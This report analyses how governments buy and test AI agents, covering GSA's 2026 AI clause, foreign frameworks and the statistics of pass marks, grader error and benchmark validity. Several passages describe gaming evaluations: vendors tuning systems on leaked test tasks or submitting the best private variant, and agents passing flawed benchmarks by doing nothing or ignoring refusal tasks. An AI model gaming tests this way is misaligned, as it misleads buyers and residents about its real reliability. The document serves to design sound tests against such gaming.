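GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in the draft released in March, gave the government the right to run automated assessments "at any time using its own benchmarks". These could test for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor the government chose. The contractor had to supply tools and interfaces for running the benchmarks automatically.

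The tests would cover the system "as deployed and configured for government users", not just the underlying model. This suits the permit agent, but unlike a chatbot, the agent would issue a real permit and charge a real card if the city ran the Alder Street task on the live system. The draft did not require the contractor to provide a test copy of the databases and payment systems that an agent acts on, so a city borrowing this wording would have to add that requirement.

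The draft classed the government's benchmarks, test data and methods as Government Data and did not require the government to disclose them to the contractor. The government could share results if it wanted the contractor to fix something.

The draft banned contractors from using Government Data to train or otherwise improve AI models. Government Data also included every prompt the government sent and every answer the system returned. If a contractor recorded the test tasks while its system attempted them, tuning the system on them would therefore have broken the contract, and the contractor would have had to delete the records when the contract ended. The government might still struggle to detect a breach, because the contractor controls its own training.

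GSA's draft overrode any conflicting commercial terms or policies of the contractor or the companies behind it, so a ban on "test or review" in a standard licence would have had no effect. The draft thus did by contract, for GSA's own purchases, roughly what Ho and colleagues want lawmakers to do for public contracts generally.

Agencies and vendors could agree to change some parts of the clause in an individual order, including the training ban and the terms on model changes. The list of adjustable parts did not include the paragraph on government evaluations. A vendor could therefore negotiate how long an agency had to try a new model, but could not use an order to remove the agency's right to test.

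Before retiring or replacing a model, the contractor had to use reasonable efforts to let the government use the old and new versions side by side, for at least 30 days with a major version and 15 with a minor one. The draft did not define "major" or "minor". The contractor also had to report certain harmful changes, such as those that materially increased bias or weakened safety guardrails, within seven days of identifying them, and give 30 days' notice before adding a new service provider.

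If the system performed badly, the government could suspend its use until the contractor dealt with the problem. If an agency ended the contract because the contractor breached the Unbiased AI Principles, the contractor had to pay the reasonable costs of decommissioning the system.

#### Objections and the June draft

GSA first gave contractors two weeks to respond to the draft clause, then extended the deadline to 3 April. It had released the draft through a routine contract update rather than formal rulemaking, according to Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026). Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) report in *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements* that industry criticised the draft's breadth, its ban on foreign AI components (which reached open-source data and research) and the unlimited licence it gave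 the government.

GSA published a revised draft on 17 June and narrowed it to systems built on large language models. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the draft would now let contractors withhold trade secrets from the documents they supply, cap their liability for decommissioning, and require an agency to give written notice and time to fix a problem before ending a contract for cause. The draft would still ban training with government data, according to a summary by PubKGroup.

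The June draft was also meant to cover companies that had no contract with the government. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, explain that its duties had to pass down the whole supply chain, from the contractor to the model's developer, operator and integrator. This is because a vendor that rents its model, as the permit agent's vendor might, cannot promise data protection, advance notice or early access to a successor unless the model's owner makes similar promises to the vendor.

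GSA received more than 75 comments on its revised AI clause over the summer. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that raised serious objections, including to the Unbiased AI Principles and the possible exclusion of open-source AI. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the clause. Nvidia argued that duties should depend on who handles government data, regardless of who made the model.

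Civil-liberties groups also objected to the ideological standards. In a joint letter, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the research group Upturn raised the Unbiased AI Principles as a main concern. A vendor can prepare for a test of factual accuracy, but it cannot easily tell what officials would count as ideological bias, and they might change their minds.

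#### The October clause

GSA issued the final text at the end of September as a class deviation, which lets it depart from its normal regulations before formal rulemaking. The clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), contracting officers could use the clause earlier and may add it to existing contracts. GSA has yet to hold a formal rulemaking, which will include another round of comments.

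The clause would cover a federal version of the permit agent. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, lists agentic systems, chatbots and document tools that use a language model among the covered products. The clause does not cover AI that a contractor uses only internally. It takes precedence over a vendor's conflicting terms, including those a user accepts by clicking a button.

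| Term | March draft | October clause |
|---|---|---|
| Government tests with its own benchmarks | On the system as deployed | Kept |
| Testing tools and interfaces | Contractor must provide them | Contractor must make best efforts to provide them |
| Side-by-side access to a successor model | Reasonable efforts; at least 30 days for a major version, 15 for a minor one | Same periods, but a looser duty if another company retires the model |
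| Notice of a harmful change | Within seven days of identifying it | Within seven days of identifying it |
| Suspension | Until the contractor resolves performance problems | At any time |
| Decommissioning costs after termination for cause | Reasonable costs, for breach of the Unbiased AI Principles | No more than 25 percent of the affected order |

GSA kept the right to test but weakened the contractor's duty to provide the access that makes this right useful. The March terms required the contractor to supply a testing interface. The October terms require only best efforts to supply one, according to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026). Zava, who writes about managing AI in organisations, recommends trying the interface during a pilot, because a demonstration on a separate connection to the model would not show how the delivered service behaves.

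It is less certain whether the October clause still keeps the government's benchmarks confidential and bans training. Zava and Will do not list either term among the changes, so both may well have survived, but an agency that depends on either should check its own contract. Federal agencies need a training ban in any case under M-25-22.

The notice of harmful changes gives agencies limited protection because the seven days start when the contractor identifies the harm. The agency may therefore hear about a change after it has taken effect, and a contractor that does not test its updates may never find a harm to report. The government's own tests are therefore the main protection against unnoticed changes.

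Access to a successor model is more useful for planning, and Zava gives an example of the dates involved. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic told developers that it would retire one of its models on 30 November, 61 days later. Where another company controls the retirement, the October clause gives the contractor five business days to pass on the notice, in this case until 7 October. The buyer would have to start testing the replacement by 31 October to get a full 30 days before the retirement. But the contractor only has to make best efforts to provide access once the replacement becomes available, so a late release could shorten the testing period.

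The October clause also requires the contractor to supply a summary of the system's intermediate actions, the models it used and the sources it consulted, where the system performs and records these functions. This summary is, in the clause's words, "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". But for the permit agent, a reliable list of actions would show evaluators whether it checked the registration before charging the fee. If the system cannot produce such a summary when the contract begins, the contractor may offer a temporary substitute while it makes best efforts to add this capability.

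GSA made its largest concession to critics on ideology. It removed the list of Unbiased AI Principles and now asks contractors to use "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, welcomed the change and said it reflected how unworkable the requirement had been, both technically and contractually. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the shorter version left less room for political misuse, though an official could still use it to pressure a vendor.

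But the government may still test for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supported testing models for bias but said she did not know exactly what that phrase meant. She feared officials could label some content ideological and refuse to work with its provider. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, which represents technology companies, welcomed many of the changes but said parts of the clause could still discourage companies from selling to the government.

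The criticism is correct that a right to test differs from an acceptance criterion. The clause lets the government choose what to measure after the contract starts and sets no score the system must reach. This freedom is useful for monitoring because officials can respond to problems nobody foresaw. Making payment depend on such tests would be unfair, since the vendor could not know what it had agreed to deliver.

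Under the October clause, an agency can suspend the system at any time without a failed test, but suspending use is not the same as refusing to pay. To get its money back, the agency would still have to rely on the ordinary inspection rules and show that the system did not conform to the contract. Without an agreed score, the parties could easily dispute whether a poor result on a secret benchmark proves that.

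### What applies to a city

Federal policy could apply to the city indirectly. Federal law lets state and local governments buy information technology through GSA's schedule contracts, and the March draft defined "Government" to include any body entitled to buy through GSA. A city ordering the permit agent through one of these contracts might therefore have had the same right to test it as a federal agency. The city would first need to check that the definition in its contract still covers it.

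Otherwise, the city depends on state law and its own negotiations. Washington State has an unusually strong law, but it covers only facial recognition. Since 2021, state and local agencies there have had to require vendors to provide an interface, or some other technical means, for independent tests of accuracy and of differences in performance between groups of people. An agency that uses the technology for decisions with legal effects must also test it in operational conditions before deployment. Vendors cannot negotiate away the permission to test or the access needed to do it, but the law does not set a minimum accuracy.

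### Europe, Britain, Australia and the IEEE

The European Union has voluntary model contract clauses for public bodies that buy AI. Experts drafted them with the European Commission's support and updated them in March 2025, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The full version follows the EU's AI Act, which requires the provider of a high-risk system to test it before release against metrics and thresholds defined in advance. This is close to an acceptance test, but the provider runs it, and the thresholds concern the system's overall purpose rather than one buyer's rules.

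The model clauses let the public body audit whether the supplier has kept its promises. By design, they leave out acceptance, payment, delivery times and liability, which the parties must cover elsewhere in the contract. A European city could use the clauses to require a tested product and still have no agreement on whether it could withhold payment after a poor test result. The permit agent would probably need only the lighter version of the clauses, because the high-risk category for public services covers essential benefits and services.

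Britain's model services contract sets out detailed acceptance procedures, though they were not written with AI in mind. The government's AI-specific advice is separate and mostly not binding. Its *Guidelines for AI procurement* (2020) and *AI Playbook* (2025) encourage buyers to plan for testing throughout a system's life and to involve technical and commercial staff early, but leave buyers to choose the tests and set the pass mark.

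In Britain, the Procurement Act 2023 requires buyers to set at least three key performance indicators for most public contracts worth more than £5 million, and to assess the supplier against them at least once a year. An authority could make an AI agent's error rate one of those indicators. However, the duty starts after the contract is signed, so it does not determine whether the authority must accept the first delivery. Many purchases of a permit agent would also fall below the threshold.

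Australia's Digital Transformation Agency publishes optional model clauses for buying AI and a technical standard for government use of AI (2025). The standard is guidance for agencies, and it covers test quality more fully than most procurement documents do. It includes setting test criteria, human review of test design, and user acceptance testing before release. An Australian permit office could use its advice to prepare the office's 200 tasks, but would still have to write the result into the contract.

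IEEE 3119-2025 is a voluntary standard for buying AI and automated decision systems, published by the IEEE, an international engineering association. It describes how a public buyer should define the problem, evaluate the vendor and the product, write the contract and monitor performance. The buyer's own staff lead this work and score what vendors tell them. The standard is most useful for making sure someone asks about testing before the contract is signed, when the buyer still has bargaining power. A city can make parts of it binding by citing them in its solicitation.

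These documents differ on who should run the tests. The AI Act makes the provider mainly responsible, GSA reserves the government's right to test, and the British, Australian and IEEE guidance mostly calls for the buyer to organise testing. The documents align more closely on timing, and nearly all call for tests before deployment and checks afterwards. None provides a ready-made score that a buyer could adopt as a condition of acceptance.

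### Scores as a condition of award or payment

It is hard to find published solicitations that name an evaluation, set a minimum score for an AI system and make award or payment depend on meeting it. The nearest examples come from research funding. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, publishes numerical targets for many of its programmes and has a government team measure each research group's results. A group that misses the targets may lose funding for the next phase. But these contracts pay for experiments that may fail, whereas a city buying a finished product expects it to work.

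Such terms may exist even though there are no published examples. Parties often agree on the test plan after the contract is awarded and keep it in an unpublished attachment. Private companies have even less reason to reveal the scores they demand.

Such terms may also be rare for practical reasons. Government buyers often order AI as a commercial subscription on the vendor's standard terms, and may pay before anyone has written a test for the buyer's own work. Choosing a fixed pass mark also takes expertise, because one set too high may drive away good bidders and one set too low commits the buyer to accepting a poor system.

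Ho and colleagues suggest building performance measures into contracts, with milestones that the vendor must meet at each stage. Federal rules already allow agencies to pay for services based on results, so this would not require new legislation, but someone would have to decide what the milestones should be. Ho and colleagues also warn that when the US government linked performance measures to agencies' budgets, agencies learned to choose goals they could reliably meet. A vendor negotiating its own milestones would have the same incentive.

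The city can copy the right to test and the trial period for a new model from GSA, and the fault levels from the British template. It will have to decide for itself how many passes to require, and 180 out of 200 may be weaker evidence than it appears.

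## What a pass mark proves statistically

The permit agent passed 184 of its 200 tasks, or 92 percent. But the city is buying work on 30,000 applications a year, and the tasks are only a sample of what those applications could contain. With another 200 tasks of the same kind, the agent would probably have scored a little higher or lower. A pass mark of 90 percent therefore rests on an estimate of the agent's true success rate, the share of tasks it would get right if the supply of such tasks never ran out. (Whether the tasks resemble real applications is a separate problem, which larger samples do not solve.)

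NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which announced a February 2026 report aimed partly at buyers of AI, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across all the similar questions the test might have contained. Generalized accuracy is harder to estimate precisely because the result also depends on which questions happened to be in the test. A test can therefore show a clear difference between two models in benchmark accuracy without establishing whether they differ in generalized accuracy.

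The city's contract sets a pass rate on the evaluation suite, but residents depend on the agent's true success rate. At 95 percent confidence, 184 passes out of 200 are consistent with a true rate from about 87 to 95 percent. The method used to calculate this range captures the true rate at least 95 times in 100. The agent has therefore met the contract, but its true rate may still be below 90 percent.

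### Buyer's risk and vendor's risk

Buyer's risk is the chance that an inadequate agent passes, and vendor's risk is the chance that an adequate one fails. Manufacturers learned to calculate both risks for buyers who could inspect only a few items from each lot. *Attribute Sampling Plans* explains that such an inspection needs a sample size and a limit on how many bad items the buyer will tolerate in the sample. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Acceptance Sampling Plans* (1973) defined "purchaser" and "supplier" risks.

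Suppose the vendor proposes a shorter test to save time, with 100 tasks and a pass mark of 90. The standard looks unchanged. If the tasks are independent and the agent's true success rate is p, the chance of exactly k passes is

C(100, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose which k tasks succeed. Adding up the results for every k from 90 to 100 gives the chance that the agent passes the test. The table compares the short test with the city's own and with one twice as long.

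| True success rate | 100 tasks, pass mark 90 | 200 tasks, pass mark 180 | 400 tasks, pass mark 360 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.6% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 85% | 10% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 58% | 56% | 54% |
| 95% | 99% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

An agent that is right 85 percent of the time would mishandle about 4,500 applications a year. It passes the short test about one time in ten and the city's own test about one time in forty, so halving the suite roughly quadruples the buyer's risk of accepting it. An agent whose true rate is exactly 90 percent has close to a 50 percent chance of passing at any test length, so a vendor that wants to be fairly sure of payment has to build a more accurate one.

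Each column of the table gives four points on an operating characteristic (OC) curve, which plots the chance of acceptance against the true quality of what the vendor delivers. In industry, the horizontal axis usually shows the percentage of defective items. *Using OC curves to balance cost and risk* describes how the user picks two points on that axis, an acceptable quality limit and a rejectable one, and the risk to allow at each. The city might call a 95 percent success rate acceptable and an 85 percent rate rejectable. With 100 tasks and a pass mark of 90, the buyer's risk is about 10 percent and the vendor's about 1 percent, which favours the vendor. Raising the pass mark to 91 lowers the buyer's risk to 5.5 percent and raises the vendor's to 2.8 percent.

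Between the two limits neither side has much protection, and narrowing that range takes many tasks. To tell an 85 percent agent from a 90 percent one, with both risks at 5 percent, the city would need nearly 500 tasks and a pass mark of about 88 percent. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends this kind of calculation, known as power analysis, for choosing the number of test items. The network excludes agents from the document's formal scope but says many of the document's practices apply to them too.

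The city could also require the test to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the true rate is above 90 percent. That would take 188 passes out of 200, or 96 out of 100 in the short test. A vendor would reasonably object, because an agent with a true rate of 95 percent would fail the 200-task test about one time in five. Both readings of "90 percent" are defensible, so if a contract names only the percentage, the parties may not discover that they read it differently until after a borderline result.

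Retests make both good and bad agents more likely to pass. If the vendor may take the short test three times, with fresh tasks each time, an agent with an 85 percent success rate passes at least once about 27 percent of the time. Retests also protect good products from bad luck, raising the chance that an agent with a 90 percent success rate passes from 58 to 93 percent. Repeating the same 100 tasks with an unchanged agent helps less, because any bad luck in the selection of tasks carries over to each attempt. A vendor that tries many variants in private and submits the best one gets a similar advantage without using up any official attempts. A contract that limits retests therefore needs to define what counts as a retest.

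### Why related tasks count for less

The calculation above assumes the tasks are independent, but people seldom write tests that way. A clerk who has written the Alder Street task can quickly make four more by changing the street, the car and the moving date. Suppose the suite consisted of 40 such families of five, and the agent always got either every task in a family right or every one wrong. The city would then have 40 independent results rather than 200, and the pass mark would be 36 families out of 40. An agent with an 85 percent success rate would pass about 26 percent of the time instead of 2.5 percent.

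Real families are less uniform than that. A common way to approximate the equivalent number of independent tasks is to divide the total by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the size of each family and r is the correlation between results within it. If r is 0.5, the city's 200 tasks provide about as much information as 67 independent ones. The city could estimate r from trial runs, or avoid most of the problem by writing one task for each rule or unusual circumstance before writing any variants.

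Running each task several times has a similar limit. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two sources of variation in an agent's average score:

variance of the score = (τ² + v/N) / M

Here M is the number of tasks and N the number of attempts at each. τ² measures how much the agent's success rate varies across tasks, and v measures how much its results vary across attempts at the same task. Adding tasks shrinks the whole expression, while adding attempts shrinks only v/N.

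Suppose the permit agent always solves half of the tasks the city might set and solves the rest 70 percent of the time, for an average of 85 percent. One attempt at each of 200 tasks gives a standard error (the score's typical error) of 2.5 percentage points. Ten attempts at each task reduce it to 1.3 points, and further attempts at the same tasks cannot reduce it below 1.1. If the city spent the same 2,000 attempts on 2,000 different tasks, the standard error would be 0.8 points. Milletarì and Kundu add that their formula assumes independently drawn tasks, that deliberately chosen or related tasks may need a different statistical model, and that repeating tasks does not correct an unrepresentative mix.

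The effect is large in current data. Li and colleagues tested each model 10,140 times, with 20 attempts at each task, but the standard error of Claude Opus 5's average score was still 1.9 points, about what 600 single attempts at unrelated tasks would give. That was too imprecise to distinguish its score of 66.5 percent from the 65.4 percent of an older model, GPT-5.4. Within a single line of business, with about 100 tasks, the best models' standard errors were mostly between 3 and 5 points.

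NIST proposes fitting a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty along with each system's ability. This often gives narrower intervals than a simple average of the same data. The method needs more assumptions, though some can be checked against the data. It suits an evaluator's report better than a payment clause, because a vendor can count passes for itself but may dispute a fitted model.

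### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

If an agent solves a given task with probability ρ on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts, called pass@k, is 1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ. Its chance of succeeding in all k attempts is ρᵏ. This is the consistency metric from τ-bench, usually written pass^k. An agent that solves a task 90 percent of the time is almost certain to succeed at least once in eight attempts, but has only about a 43 percent chance of succeeding in all eight.

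An average of 90 percent over a whole suite does not show how likely an agent is to solve a particular task, or to solve it eight times in a row. One agent might have a 90 percent chance on every task. Another might always solve 90 percent of the tasks and never solve the rest, so it would solve 90 percent of them eight times in a row. NIST gives a milder example from two sets of reasoning problems on which language models averaged about 83 percent. On word problems about small tables of data, the models' results were fairly consistent on each question but varied from question to question. On problems about whether an argument is valid, results varied less between questions and more between attempts at the same question.

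A resident normally applies once, so the single-attempt average is the better guide to how many applications will go wrong. The repeated runs show what the city can do about those failures. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) makes this distinction. If the agent always fails on company cars, the city can send those applications to a clerk, but this doesn't work when different applications fail on each run.

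Current agents differ greatly in how consistently they solve the same task. In Li and colleagues' test, the open-weight model Kimi-K3 averaged 57.4 percent, nine points behind Claude Opus 5, but solved only 17.6 percent of tasks on all 20 attempts, 30 points behind. A smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, solved 89 percent of the tasks at least once but only 11 percent every time. If Claude Opus 5 had been equally likely to solve every task, it would have solved almost none of them on all 20 attempts. It actually solved 47.5 percent of them every time, which means that it handles close to half of the tasks very dependably and that most of its failures are on the rest.

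Consistency also depends on the kind of decision. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analytical work, sorts tasks into ones where the agent should go ahead, divert or stop. GPT-6 Astra was consistent on "stop" tasks, solving each one either on all three attempts or on none. Claude Sonnet 5 was more consistent on "stop" tasks than on "go" tasks, and GLM-5.3-Flash showed the opposite pattern. On "divert" tasks, 11 of the 13 agents did not get every decision right on all three attempts at any task, and the best agent did so on about 11 percent of tasks. The permit agent has to refer doubtful cases to a clerk, which seems closest to the "divert" category. If the suite contained only a few such tasks, an agent could fail all of them and still reach the overall pass mark.

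Programming agents show the same gap. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), scores were two to three times as high when agents had to succeed on at least one of three attempts as when they had to succeed on all three. Newer models are not reliably closing this gap. Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability improved only slightly across 24 months of model releases, and that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

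Many published scores cannot show how much an agent's results vary between runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticises other work for reporting only single-attempt success, too often from one run. Its own experiment ran each of 500 tasks ten times. A buyer comparing two vendors' brochures should ask how many runs produced each figure, and whether the vendor counted a task as solved after one success or several.

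The choice of estimator also affects the result. Suppose an agent solves a task in nine of ten trial runs, and we want to estimate its chance of eight successes in a row. The unbiased method is to take every possible set of eight runs from the ten and calculate the share that contain no failure, which is 9 out of 45, or 20 percent. Calculating 0.9⁸ instead gives 43 percent, and this method overestimates the chance on average. Either estimate is very rough for a single task, but over a whole suite the bias can be enough to decide a close result.

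The city would be unwise to replace its metric with success on all eight attempts and keep the pass mark at 90 percent. An agent equally good at every task would need a success rate of about 98.7 percent on each to average 90 percent on the new metric, so few vendors would bid. The city could instead keep the single-attempt pass mark and add a lower one for repeated success, perhaps only on the tasks that involve money or a refusal.

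### Rare and serious failures

Averages are a poor guide to rare, serious failures such as double charges. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety violations out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99 percent of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1 percent would still average well. They recommend treating safety as a hard constraint instead. In their analysis of τ-bench, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation.

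Adding a ban on double charges to the pass mark gives less protection than it seems to. An agent that charges twice in 1 percent of cases has about a 13 percent chance (0.99²⁰⁰) of completing 200 independent tasks without a double charge. It would then charge about 300 residents twice in the first year.

To show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 percent, the city needs enough independent trials that an agent with a 1 percent failure rate would have at most a 5 percent chance of passing them all. The smallest n that satisfies 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05 is 299, so the agent must complete 299 trials without a failure. Each tenfold cut in the limit requires about ten times as many trials. A limit of 1 in 1,000 requires 2,995 trials without a failure, and 1 in 10,000 requires 29,956, which is about the number of applications the city receives in a year.

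Only tasks in which the failure could happen count towards the total. If 60 of the city's 200 tasks involve a payment and none produces a double charge, the agent could still double-charge almost 5 percent of payments. The city also can't reach 299 by running the Alder Street task 299 times, because that would show only how the agent handles that task.

If one of the 299 trials produces a double charge, the test no longer rules out a failure rate above 1 percent, although the best single estimate is a third of 1 percent. If the contract doesn't say how to treat a single failure, the vendor might cite that estimate to argue that the agent should pass. A plan that tolerates one failure needs 473 trials for the same confidence, and the parties have to choose that plan before testing starts. If they extend the test only after seeing a failure, they give an inadequate agent a second chance to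 pass.

Testing alone is an impractical way to show that failures are very rare. Rabanser and colleagues mention aviation's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which no one could establish by counting test flights without an error. It would be easier for the city to have the payment system refuse a second charge for the same application. A few tests of that block would give the city more assurance than thousands of error-free runs by the agent.

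### When the grader is wrong

All the calculations so far assume that the grader's verdicts are correct. Suppose the grader passes a share s of the correct attempts and wrongly passes a share f of the failed ones. If θ is the agent's true success rate, the rate the city observes will average

s × θ + f × (1 − θ)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives this relationship in slightly different notation. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the example of a model grader that rejects 10 percent of correct answers and passes 30 percent of wrong ones, so s is 0.9 and f is 0.3. With that grader, an agent whose true rate is 50 percent would appear to score 60 percent, and one whose true rate is 95 percent would appear to score 87 percent. The errors cancel at a true rate of 75 percent, so the grader overstates the scores of agents below that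 rate and understates the scores of those above it.

With such a grader, even a perfect agent would average 90 percent on the short permit test and fail it 42 percent of the time. A lenient grader moves the risk to the buyer. If it passes 99 percent of correct attempts and 40 percent of failed ones, an agent that succeeds 85 percent of the time will average just over 90 percent, and its chance of passing the test rises from 10 percent to about 60 percent.

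*Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a model grader caught only about one in five of the failure patterns of transaction agents in live use. That figure counts kinds of failure, so it does not directly give the share of failed applications a grader would catch. But if the city's grader missed four in five failed attempts and passed every correct one, an agent that succeeds 85 percent of the time would score 97 percent. *Catching One in Five* concludes that a near-zero failure rate from a weak grader is almost no evidence of the real rate.

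When s and f are known, the correction is simple:

θ = (observed rate − f) / (s − f)

If a judge passes 90 percent of correct outputs (s = 0.9) and 30 percent of incorrect ones (f = 0.3), an observed pass rate of 81 percent is corrected to (0.81 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.3), or 85 percent. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the corrected rate becomes unstable when the denominator, s − f, is small. If s is 0.95 and f is 0.8, an error of one percentage point in the observed rate moves the corrected rate by almost seven points, and a pass could depend on a single task.

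The city would have to estimate s and f by having clerks grade some of the same attempts. This is harder with a good agent because it produces few failures. An agent that is right 90 percent of the time fails about 20 of 200 tasks. If the grader catches 14 of those, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 46 to 88 percent. The city could add failed attempts by earlier versions or other vendors' agents, but only if the grader makes the same mistakes on them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also discusses a method that starts from the human-graded average and uses the model's grades on the other attempts to make that estimate more precise.

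An answer key can also be wrong, in which case even an accurate comparison with it gives the wrong verdict. Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks because earlier research had found errors in them, such as wrong answers and ambiguous instructions. Agents scored markedly higher on the remaining 26. Running more attempts or applying the correction formula would not have revealed the problem, because every run used the same faulty key.

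The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends human checks on a representative sample of automated grades, but the city's suite is small enough to check in full. Two clerks working separately could read all 200 final messages in a few days and settle their disagreements before anyone calculates the score. The money that depends on the result would easily justify their time, and the vendor would have one less reason to contest the result if the agent missed the pass mark by a task or two.

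## Whether the tests measure the work being bought

Even if the two clerks settle every grade correctly, the city knows only how the agent performs on these 200 tasks under these grading rules. Validity is the degree to which a test score reflects performance on the work the buyer needs done.

A suite can lack validity because it contains the wrong mix of tasks. Suppose 70 percent of the city's applications are simple renewals and the rest involve a complication, such as a company car or a recent move. An agent that correctly handles 98 percent of renewals and 70 percent of complicated cases will get about 90 percent of real applications right. If the clerks write 180 renewals and 20 complicated tasks because renewals are quicker to write, the agent will average 95 percent. If they split the suite evenly, it will average 84 percent and almost certainly fail. The city can avoid this by matching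 the suite's mix of tasks to its own records, or by weighting each group's results by its share of real applications.

The suite may also count the wrong thing as success. The city passes an attempt if the final records are correct and the last message is clear. An agent could pass every task while asking each applicant for documents five separate times. The score doesn't measure how quickly permits are issued or how many hours of clerical work are saved, which may be the results the city wants.

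A grader can misapply a sensible definition of success. The Alder Street applicant needs to learn that the permit ends on 2 May. A program that only searches the message for "2 May" would pass a message saying the permit does not end on 2 May, and another listing every date in the month. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) includes both errors in a checklist for people who build agent tests. In the paper, "task validity" means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability being tested, and "outcome validity" means that the grader passes an attempt if and only if the attempt succeeded. A suite could meet both conditions and still not account for the applicant's five trips to find documents.

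### Why no published benchmark fits

The city could save much of this work by adopting a published benchmark, but Rystrøm and colleagues looked for one that met the needs of public bodies and found none.

They derived six criteria from seven established theories about bureaucracy, automation and the spread of technology. A benchmark should use realistic tasks that are meaningful on their own, and link them into a process where later steps depend on earlier ones. It should also cover tasks specific to the public sector, report what the agent costs to run, and report whether it treats different groups fairly. The emphasis on process comes partly from past failures, such as the Dutch benefits scandal and Michigan's unemployment-fraud software. Reviewers of these failures often found that too much attention had gone to the decision and too little to the steps around it. A permit suite that always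 starts with a complete file would have the same weakness, because it would leave out the work clerks do to chase missing documents.

A keyword search for work on language models, agents and benchmarks produced about 1,300 papers. The researchers labelled 54 papers by hand, with two people assigned to each, and used them to refine the instructions for a language model that labelled the full set. In the hand-labelled sample, they judged 47 percent of the benchmarks realistic, 24 percent specific to the public sector and 9 percent process-based. They chose this sample to include every category, so these shares do not describe the whole field.

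In the full analysis, 20.7 percent of papers reported cost, 1.9 percent reported fairness, and 77.6 percent reported neither. Only one paper, a multilingual test of web agents, reported both. Eight benchmarks were both process-based and specific to the public sector, covering courts, climate finance, logistics and security. No benchmark met all the criteria, mainly because few dealt with public-sector work or reported both metrics.

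The model's labels agreed poorly with human labels on which benchmarks were process-based, and the model applied that label much more often. Rystrøm and colleagues argue that this generous labeling makes their negative result safer, but the model labeled fewer benchmarks as relevant to the public sector than people did, so it may have missed some. The overall finding depends more on cost and fairness, where the model's labels matched the human ones well. It is probably right about the benchmarks available at the start of 2026.

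The criteria would be too strict as a checklist for a single purchase. Rystrøm and colleagues call them an ideal, set without considering effort or feasibility, and suggest that a benchmark is more informative to a public body the more of them it meets. The city meets some almost automatically, because its tasks come from its own permit office and each runs from an application to a decision. It does not need a suite that would also suit a court or a tax agency.

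Fairness is harder to dismiss, because a permit office that wrongly refuses people who write poor English may be breaking the law, and a 92 percent average could hide the problem. The city's suite is too small to measure the difference in accuracy between these applicants and others well. If 40 of the 200 tasks came from them and the agent got about 90 percent right, the margin of error on that difference would be about ten percentage points. The city would learn more by writing the same 40 applications twice, once in fluent English and once in poor English, and comparing each pair of results.

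### Errors in published agent benchmarks

The city can make the same mistakes as experienced researchers when it writes its own suite. Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist to ten widely used agent benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten had weaknesses in how they reported results. The errors were often large, and not all of them raised the agent's score.

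| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing counts as success when the right answer is to refuse | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
| WebArena, tasks on websites | The grader ignores irrelevant extra text and accepts some empty replies | Up to 5.2% too high |
| KernelBench, code for graphics chips | Tests vary the numbers in the input but not its shape or memory layout | About 31 points too high |
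| OSWorld, browser tasks | Live websites changed and broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low for one leading agent |
| CVE-Bench, attacks on web software | The grader looked for a delay command in a log without checking that it ran | About 33 points too high |

The airline result is the most relevant to the permit agent. An agent running on GPT-4o, a capable model when τ-bench appeared, scored 35 percent, less than the agent that did nothing. If 40 of the city's 200 tasks call for a refusal, and the grader checks only that no permit appears, an agent that ignores those applications will pass all 40. It can then reach the pass mark by passing 140 of the remaining 160 tasks, or 87.5 percent. The city can prevent this by requiring a recorded refusal and a message with the correct reason.

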